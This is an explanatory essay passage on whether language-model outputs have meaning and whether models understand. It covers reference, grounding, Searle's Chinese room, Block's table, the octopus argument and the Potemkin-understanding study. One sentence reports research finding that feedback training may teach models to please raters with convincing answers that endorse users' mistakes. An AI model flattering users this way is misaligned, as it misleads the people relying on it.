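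Stone and Stojnić's account implies that one translation may be right for the learner of French, depending on which word the model selected. A researcher might find out which word that was by examining the vectors. But there may not always be an answer, because the model output "bat" before generating the rest of the sentence, and neither sense may have been clearly more active at that point. Stone and Stojnić accept that an output may contain no word at all when the process goes wrong, although they think this is rare. They would have to say whether a "bat" with neither sense clearly more active is one of these failures.

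### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke repeats the claim in a text message. His one substantive belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, yet he has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

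A model could train on the same sentence that Luke read. Its lack of contact with the world doesn't prove that its words refer to nothing, since Luke has had no contact with Peano either. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange text messages through a screen. They suggest that most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. They argue that whether a model can refer depends on whether it belongs to a speech community, and they leave open whether it does.

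According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 that generated texts can inherit the reference of proper names and some related terms through chains of use. Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021 that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training.

Externalists face an objection based on the work of Saul Kripke, who helped found their tradition. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have this intention and so cannot inherit the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention may be very slight, since young children refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.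 Stone and Stojnić say that the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with the same spelling. On that view, a speaker who hasn't coined a word keeps the old one and its meaning, and needs no further intention.

Shared names cause more trouble. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no dominant source in the training text. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. Rhee accepts that models can inherit reference, but argues that a chain of use doesn't explain how a model tells Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that an expression has a profile of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections. Training turns this profile into numerical relations, and the context then activates the relevant part. This would help with Muhammad's credit score,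 as long as the conversation contains enough information to identify which Muhammad is meant.

In a related proposal that compares language models with photocopiers, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that generated text gets its meaning from the training text, partly because models are sensitive to whether people could understand what they produce. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. To show that models are different, they imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to the statistics, not to whether anyone can understand the text.

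An externalist can accept this example and still hold that the outputs mean something. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Putnam's Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition. People there use "water" just as people on Earth do, but their word refers to the other liquid. Two models with identical weights could likewise produce sentences about different things if their training texts had different histories. This reply defends the idea that outputs inherit reference, but not the claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility.

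The learner's sentence is hard for externalists because "bat" has two histories, and a model's training text contains both. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that models may belong to many speech communities, which might make much of their reference indeterminate, but add that the same is true of people to a lesser degree. Their approach works better for "Madrid is the capital of Spain", where the surrounding words identify a single city.

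### Relations among words

Another approach, conceptual role semantics, identifies a word's meaning with its role in reasoning. For example, a person who uses "and" to mean conjunction will infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and will infer each of them from "A and B". According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this approach in 2022 to argue that at least some generated words are meaningful.

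Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND gate has the same structure. Its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the 1s might represent a high voltage or a bright light. They argue that the pattern expresses conjunction only if A and B express propositions, and they deny that generated sentences do. This objection depends on their earlier argument about intentions. If the generated sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" expresses a proposition for some other reason, it can take the place of A, and the objection no longer applies.

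Distributional semantics relates a word's meaning to the contexts in which people use it. Language models apply this idea by giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 how some colour words correspond to numerical colour codes. GPT-3 then did well at giving the codes for colour words it had not been shown. This suggests that relations among colour words partly match relations among colours.

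Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think such a match is enough for reference, because one can find matching structures almost anywhere. They allow that relations may be enough for words like "and" and "but", which don't stand for things. Nearby words such as "wings" or "innings" would favour one sense of "bat", but "stuck" and "window" in the learner's sentence fit either.

### Connecting vectors to the world

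The psychologist Stevan Harnad had raised a similar difficulty in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary without knowing any Chinese, so that each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Harnad thought that early AI systems, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, faced the same problem, and he proposed connecting some of their symbols to sensory representations.

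Language models compute with vectors instead of such symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this change does not solve the problem. They distinguish five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state to a thing in the world | "Paris" to the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept to perception and movement | "Football" to the sight of a pitch and the action of kicking |
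| Relational | A word to other words | "Bachelor" to "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding to another's | Asking someone to repeat an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | A word to stored information | A patient's symptoms to rules in a medical database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them is about the world. To show that this applies even to sensory data, they imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A model that learned to predict these recordings would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But like a language model, it would have only records of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither training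 on images nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

They look instead for a causal connection with the right kind of history. Smoke carries information about fire, but being caused by fire isn't enough to make it represent fire. A representation can also be wrong, which requires a standard of success. Cells in the visual cortex have such a standard because evolution selected them for detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

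Language models get information about the world through the people who wrote their training text. Most people also learned about enriched uranium from others, and their statements are still about uranium. The standard of success is harder to find, because predicting the next token is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it mainly in training on human feedback. When developers ask people to rank answers partly by truthfulness, they reward outputs that match the facts. The model then acquires the function of producing true statements, and it fails at that function when an output is false.

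Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. According to research that Stone and Stojnić cite, raters without expertise often prefer convincing answers that support a user's mistake, so the training may give models the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that representations can be systematically wrong, as when prey animals react to predators that aren't there. That explains how an unreliable system can still represent things, but it doesn't establish that the training selected for truth rather than approval. Automatic checks of mathematical answers or programs don't depend on raters' opinions, but they don't connect the word "Madrid" to a city.

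*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection by asking what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a system understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand. If they are right, grounding would explain how a generated sentence can be about Madrid without a reader to interpret it, which matters for literal meaning whether or not the system understands anything.

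Their account doesn't help the learner of French, because a practice sentence doesn't have to be true. Even if the sentence described a real window and a rater had to check it, the rater would first have to decide which kind of bat to look for. The standard that was supposed to give the sentence its meaning would then depend on how the rater had already read it.

### If the user chooses the reading

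The learner can settle the matter in advance by asking for a sentence about an animal. Stone and Stojnić's account allows her request to affect which word the model selects, because the vector for "bat" depends on the words before it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something similar when they say that the meaning of a generated "tall" is indeterminate unless the output is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. Yet they also say that "bat" has no definite meaning in the answer about flying mammals. They might explain the difference by saying that the user's question didn't contain "bat", so the answer had no earlier use to borrow from, but they would then have to say how much a prompt must contain for a generated word to borrow its meaning.

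If she chooses only after seeing the sentence, then on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory she is giving it an ersatz meaning, and a classmate who chooses the cricket bat has made no mistake either. On Stone and Stojnić's theory, she is guessing which word the model selected, and her guess doesn't change which word that was. She could ask the chatbot which bat it meant, but it would generate its reply from the conversation so far, and the reply might not match the earlier selection.

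A reader's choice of interpretation also affects whether she counts the output as correct. If she always picks the interpretation that makes a sentence true, she will judge a chatbot to be right more often than if she picks at random. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend the interpretation that is likely to give the reader the most knowledge, which is sensible for someone trying to learn about bats. An examiner measuring a chatbot's accuracy should fix the interpretation before checking the facts. Otherwise, part of the score reflects her own skill at making sense of the answers.

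The disagreement matters less once a person uses the sentence herself. If the learner later sees an animal in her window and texts "A bat is stuck in the window" to a neighbour, she has the intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, and her sentence is about the animal. Someone who reads a generated draft and sends it as their own message can give it meaning in the same way.

A bank's program may refuse a loan in a letter that nobody at the bank reads before it goes out. By Stone and Stojnić's account, the letter means that the bank has refused the loan. They trace the meaning of a traditional form letter to the people who designed it, but nobody at the bank chose the sentences in this one. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the letter has no meaning, although the applicant has good reason to believe that she won't get the money.

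## Whether following rules can amount to understanding

The bank's letter could be meaningful even if the program that produced it understood nothing about loans. A program follows rules, and Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that following rules, however good they are, is not enough for understanding.

### The man in the room

Searle, an American philosopher, was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored outline of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands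 such stories. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by their shapes. They then send a third batch and more rules, which tell him which characters to pass back out. He doesn't know that they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and his replies answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

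The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the narrow version of the argument, which we can write in symbols. Let R(s, C) mean that system s runs program C, and U(s) that s understands Chinese. Strong AI then claims that some program C makes every system that runs it understand:

∃C ∀s (R(s, C) → U(s))

Searle replies that he could run any program a programmer proposes and still not understand Chinese. If so, no program is enough to make whoever runs it understand Chinese.

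In 1984, he gave a broader argument:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The thought experiment is meant to support the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics. The man has all the syntax a program could give him, and the characters still mean nothing to him. But this is a single case, so someone could accept everything Searle says about the man and still deny the general claim.

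Other critics say that a program is purely formal only when it isn't running, whereas a running computer is a physical machine whose states cause one another. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could answer that a baker also needs flour, while the same program can run on almost anything, including water pipes. They would then disagree about whether the way a machine's states cause one another could produce understanding, whatever the machine is made of.

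### Whether something other than the man understands

The man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

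The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that a part of someone can do what the person cannot. For example, modules in the brain solve tensor equations that enable people to catch cricket balls, though most of those people could not solve one themselves. Searle had considered the idea that the man contains a separate subsystem for Chinese, and said it would know only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", while the subsystem for English knows that the story is about hamburgers. But this is how the symbols seem to the man, and the dispute is about whether they mean more to the subsystem.

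In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. This avoids the complication of one man doing everything. Mickevich's hero concludes that simulated thinking is not thinking, but the students' ignorance of Portuguese doesn't establish that. No single neuron in a translator's brain understands Portuguese either, yet the translator does. The systems reply shows that Searle cannot infer the system's ignorance from the man's, but the only reason it gives to think the system understands is the quality of the system's answers.

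A related suggestion is that running the program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. David Cole calls this the virtual mind reply in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and he has defended it by imagining questions put to the room. If someone asks the room how tall it is and what it had for breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle or draw on his beliefs and memories. The same program could also answer in Korean, give a different life story, and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if there is any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle.

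Searle's remarks about subsystems are the closest he came to an answer in 1980, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin considered his response inadequate. The physicist Roger Penrose sided with Searle because he found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his own consciousness. Cole's conclusion is conditional. He has shown that the man's failure to understand doesn't settle whether there is understanding in the room, but he hasn't shown that a second mind exists there. A character in a novel also has traits that the novelist lacks, and nobody infers from this that the character has a mind.

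### Cameras, neurons and other people

Some critics agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but think a computer in a robot body could. The robot would have a camera, arms and legs, and could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle points out that critics who make this robot reply concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, because they add causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and has only more symbols to match.

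The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle had shown only that putting a little man in the robot's head creates the wrong kind of causal connection between its symbols and the world. Another kind might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. The externalists from the previous section have a further reason to resist Searle's argument. They hold that a word can refer to something even if the speaker knows little about it, so whether the robot's symbols refer to hamburgers does not depend on what the man knows. Searle never accepted such theories of meaning. Who is right therefore depends on which theory is correct, and even if the symbols do refer, that might not be enough for understanding.

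The brain simulator reply imagines a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. Supporters of the reply argue that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too. Searle responds with a system of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse and the man opens and closes the valves. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the power of real neurons to produce mental states.

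Searle's water-pipe example depends more on the reader's sense that plumbing cannot think than on what the man operating the pipes fails to understand. In a commentary on Searle's paper, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, Pylyshyn suggested, she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words. Searle can accept this, but he then needs to explain what the chips lack and when the meaning would disappear.

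According to the other minds reply, people judge from behaviour that other people understand, so they should judge a computer in the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say that others have minds, not how they know it. He grants that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he would withdraw the attribution once he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

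Searle is right that evidence of understanding is different from understanding itself. But people couldn't directly check whether an alien visitor understood them either, and few would need a brain scan to decide that it did. Natural selection raises a harder problem for Searle, because it acts on what organisms do. If a system that understands nothing could behave exactly like one that understands, selection could not have favoured understanding over mere processing. Asking a system whether it understands doesn't help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT said in 2024 that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning.

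### Dennett's objection and Block's table

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that leads readers to a conclusion without giving them a good reason for it. He objected partly to how it treats speed, which he thought was essential to intelligence because a creature that responds too slowly cannot look after itself. If a program needs 100 billion multiplications for each word, which is realistic for a large language model, a man doing one multiplication a second would take more than 3,000 years to produce a single word. Readers who find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese are picturing someone shuffling a few slips of paper, which is nothing like that process.

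The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland offered a parallel from physics. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and wrongly concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet by hand produces waves that oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Maudlin disagreed that slowness could affect understanding, since the existence of aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Speed may therefore matter less than the reader's inability to picture the process at any speed. Dennett and the Churchlands weaken the support for Searle's claim about syntax, but the claim could still be true even if his story is misleading.

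In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block reached part of Searle's conclusion with a much simpler machine. He defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. In his example, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way. Every reply is sensible because a programmer thought of it in advance, and the machine only looks it up.

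Nobody could build this table. If each of 20 successive remarks had 1,000 sensible options, it would have to store 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, since he is attacking the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity to answer sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. A fixed table would have trouble with a question about this morning's news. But if Block is right that the table could match an intelligent person's answers, then correct answers alone do not settle whether a system understands. Unlike Searle's example, which implies that no program could understand, Block's leaves open that a program with better processing would.

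### Borrowed meaning and the powers of brains

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of mental states, which are about things without anyone interpreting them, from the derived intentionality of language, which is about things only because people interpret it. He treats computers like language, writing that any intentionality they appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those ...".

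Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality because he thought all intentionality is derived. In his view, people attribute beliefs to one another, to animals and to machines because doing so helps to predict behaviour, and there is no deeper fact behind these attributions. Others keep the idea of original intentionality but deny that it needs a mind. A photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it thinks it is someone else, because Turing was in front of the camera. On this account, a robot's sentence about its own location could be about that location before anyone read it.

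Searle thought original intentionality came from the causal powers of the brain. He compared it to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, and remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might also have these powers, and so might an artificial machine, but the machine would have them because of its physical properties, not its program.

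Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, works only if understanding is like rain in this respect. A simulated calculation of 7 × 8 is a real calculation, and an artificial heart really pumps blood. Chalmers suggests that simulating something reproduces it whenever the thing depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Understanding may or may not depend only on that, and Searle's appeal to causal powers doesn't help us find out, because he never specified which properties of neurons matter.

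None of the premises of Searle's argument mentions consciousness, but he relies on it when he says it is obvious to him that he doesn't understand the Chinese stories. He treats what he can notice about his own mind as decisive. The philosopher Larry Hauser objected that Searle might understand the stories without being aware of it. This is hard to believe of a man who cannot say what any of the Chinese characters mean, but Searle has no such inner report to rely on when he judges whether a system or a robot understands.

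In later work, Searle held that intentional states must be at least potentially conscious, and in 2010 he said the room shows that programs do not suffice for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift to consciousness. If understanding requires conscious experience, the main question is whether a program could be conscious, and the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't answer it. Someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities or connections with the world can agree that the room contains no new consciousness and still say that it contains understanding.

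### The octopus and the bear

Searle's argument applies to every possible program, but in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower claim about systems that learn from text alone. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Bender and Koller distinguish form, the observable marks of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions they express. They argue that a language model cannot learn meaning because it trains only on form, and nothing in the form reveals those intentions.

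Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land, but it becomes very good at predicting how one of them will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

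The octopus story has not held up well as a prediction about what text-trained systems can output, since chatbots now readily give advice about bears. The octopus had read only the messages of two people, who may never have mentioned bears, while a language model has read a lot of advice about wild animals. But Bender and Koller also make a claim about meaning, which a good answer doesn't refute, because an octopus that had read every book on bears could give excellent advice without ever having seen one.

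That claim depends heavily on their definition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* separates linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate by using it. The octopus has no access to the islander's intentions except through the messages. People who read letters from strangers are in the same position, although they have experience of the world to draw on. A further argument would be needed to show that a system without that experience could not learn the linguistic meaning of "stick" either.

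### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller's second example is easier to make precise. They doubted that a system could learn what programs do from source code alone, since the code doesn't include the outputs. One counterargument is that programmers write tests into their code. With a line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, a programmer asserts that two expressions have the same value, and such assertions are usually true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a system could learn from them.

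Their learner may choose any two expressions, e and e′, and any context κ, meaning the text before and after. An oracle then reports whether the two have the same value there:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner uses these answers to give every expression a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can always tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation and treat it as a form of understanding.

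Emulation is possible for languages called strongly transparent, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the target. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the target's representation. The first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so they get the same position, and the second program can determine that they are equal. The search always ends because the target itself is on the list.

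This learner works out which expressions are equal, but not that they are about numbers. Its representations would fit anything else with the same structure equally well, as in Hofstadter's pq-system. Searle would not count that as understanding, even when the learner gets every equality right.

When the value of an expression depends on its context, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages based on Python, each with its own fixed number M, which may be infinite. The context sets a number n, and the function `leq()` returns True if n is less than M. Suppose M is infinite. A learner checks whether `leq()` equals True for various values of n, always gets yes, and has to stop at some point, say after trying values up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, so it ends up with the same representations in both cases. But when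 n is 1,001, `leq()` is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the representations must give a wrong result for at least one of the two languages.

The proof gives the learner more help than real text would, because the oracle answers any question and never makes a mistake. But it also requires perfect results for every n, however large. If n could not exceed one million, the learner could find the cut-off in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person who had only the oracle's answers could not distinguish the two languages either, so the result shows a limit on what finite evidence can establish and does not identify something people have that programs lack.

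Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "that dog" refers to depends on which dog is there. They expect this dependence on the situation to make natural language harder to learn from text, but leave a precise version of that claim to future work. They also leave open what would happen if the learner could tolerate occasional errors or had other sources of information.

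### Models with images, feedback and tools

Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, observe that the way developers train a model limits what it can learn about the world. They thought scepticism about future models' ability to understand language might be premature, but did not think it obvious that such models would understand it. Since then, developers have given many models other sources of information, including training on images, more feedback, and connections to search engines and other software. These additions affect the arguments differently.

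If Searle's argument works, it also works against models that process images, train on feedback and search the web. An image reaches the model as numbers, which the man in the room could receive on paper. Training on feedback changes the model's parameters, and he could follow rules for revising his own rule book. For a web search, he would pass out one string of characters and get another back. Searle's answer to the robot reply already covered cameras and motors. The objections to that answer also apply, and they have more support here, because a model that looks up today's weather and corrects its forecast has a causal connection with the weather that a text-only model lacks. It is still unclear whether this is the right kind of connection, a question Fodor could not answer.

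Bender and Koller's argument does not apply as they stated it, because these models no longer learn from linguistic form alone. An octopus that received photographs of bears and heard whether its advice had worked would have much better evidence of what the islanders were talking about. A critic could reply that photographs are only more data. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly used their brain implant example to argue that sensory records do not by themselves connect a system to the world. But the critic would then need a theory of what does make the connection, and the octopus story doesn't include one.

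Merrill and colleagues' theorem does not settle the question for such models. A model that can run code, for example, can print M instead of inferring it from a series of yes-or-no answers. Images and human ratings would count as further oracles in their framework, and they left the effect of combining several oracles as an open problem.

None of these changes affects Block's example. In principle, a table could also list a suitable action for every sequence of camera images and search results, so good performance with tools is no more conclusive as evidence of understanding than good conversation. But language models are not tables of this kind. Even a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters is far too small to hold 10⁶⁰ conversations, so it must produce most of its answers in some other way. Researchers can examine how it produces them, and on Block's view the method is relevant to whether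 the model understands.

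## Whether correct answers show a grasp of the concepts

Developers report how their language models score on tests written for school pupils, medical students and young mathematicians, and readers tend to take a high score as a sign that a model has grasped the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked what would justify that conclusion. They were asking about existing systems, unlike Block, who had imagined a lookup table that nobody could build.

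### Why exams work on people

An exam can test people's understanding with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, because people misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can find it by reading one. Examiners know the usual mistakes and choose questions that expose them.

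Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. (This is a different use of the word from the logicians' formal interpretation.) Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

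If f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets every keystone question right must have understood the concept. Suppose people only ever have two ideas of a haiku, the correct 5-7-5 and the incorrect 5-8-5. A single 5-7-5 poem about a frog is a keystone, because anyone who accepts it as a haiku has the right idea. Now suppose a program accepts every 5-7-5 poem except those that mention snow. No person would make this mistake, so no examiner would think to check for it. The program accepts the frog poem and passes, although it has the wrong concept.

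The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with f* on a whole keystone set but differs elsewhere. Exams for people are therefore valid tests for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can. Without that assumption, a high score still predicts high scores on similar questions, but it doesn't show that the model can use the concept for anything else.

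The framework requires f to match f* on every string. A poet who knows what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables in "every", which teachers would call a slip. The framework doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings, so a failure rate means little unless we know how often people who understand the concept fail at the same task.

### Definitions and what models do with them

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy; and 9 concepts from game theory, such as the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers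 judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct.

The models then had to use the concepts they had defined. In the classification task, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, they produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as a text about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for example by completing an incomplete haiku.

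| Task | Reported failure rate, given a correct definition | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27 or 28 per cent |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The first rate is about twice the actual share of errors. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification errors to make guessing score 1. The paper describes this doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, which excludes tasks such as writing a sonnet. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, nevertheless halves all three rates, which gives 20 per cent for generation and editing. The detailed results are consistent with only the classification errors having been doubled. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have a rate of 1.00 for generating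 games, with a standard error of zero, which makes sense only if every one of their games was wrong.

A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in humans, because people can memorize it. Turing recommended oral examinations for this reason. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether it got ten further examples right. The results were only modestly better with the longer test.

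A more serious gap is that nobody gave the tasks to people. The LessWrong post's author also regrets this, but guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30 per cent of the time. The researchers rely instead on mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, and some of their examples are convincing. GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it answered that the word didn't rhyme. A person who can explain the scheme and hear the error would normally fix the line.

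Other tasks are harder to judge without a human comparison. In one game theory task, models had to produce a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better unless another does worse. Some versions also ruled out repeated payoffs. An economics student could understand the concept and still get the table wrong on the first attempt. Failure rates for generating games ranged from 0.22 for Claude 3.5 to 1.00.

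The pattern was different for psychological biases. The models were fairly good at writing examples, with failure rates between 0 and 0.27, but they did badly at spotting biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. With the scaling undone, they got between 31 and 41 per cent of these wrong. The standard was the majority vote of three psychologists. Experts may disagree about whether a man's complaint about his secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism", and a model that sided with the outvoted psychologist counted as wrong.

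### Models that contradict themselves

A model that fails these tasks might have a consistent but mistaken concept, like the person who writes 5-8-5 haikus, or no stable concept at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and counterexamples of each concept, then showed each model its own output in a separate query and asked whether that output was an instance of the concept. The average incoherence score was 0.22, again on a scale where guessing scores 1, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, in fewer than 2 per cent.

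This result is a problem for the framework as well as for the models. If a model accepts a string in one query and rejects it in the next, no single function f describes its behavior, and "the model's interpretation" is at best an average over its answers.

In a further test, models answered questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Whenever a model got one right, it wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded versions in which it had been told to include a subtle error. The model's grades were wrong, or at odds with its own answers, about 31 per cent of the time, which the researchers report as a rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound on potemkins, because either the answer or the grade must have been mistaken, and the model will have missed some mistakes when grading.

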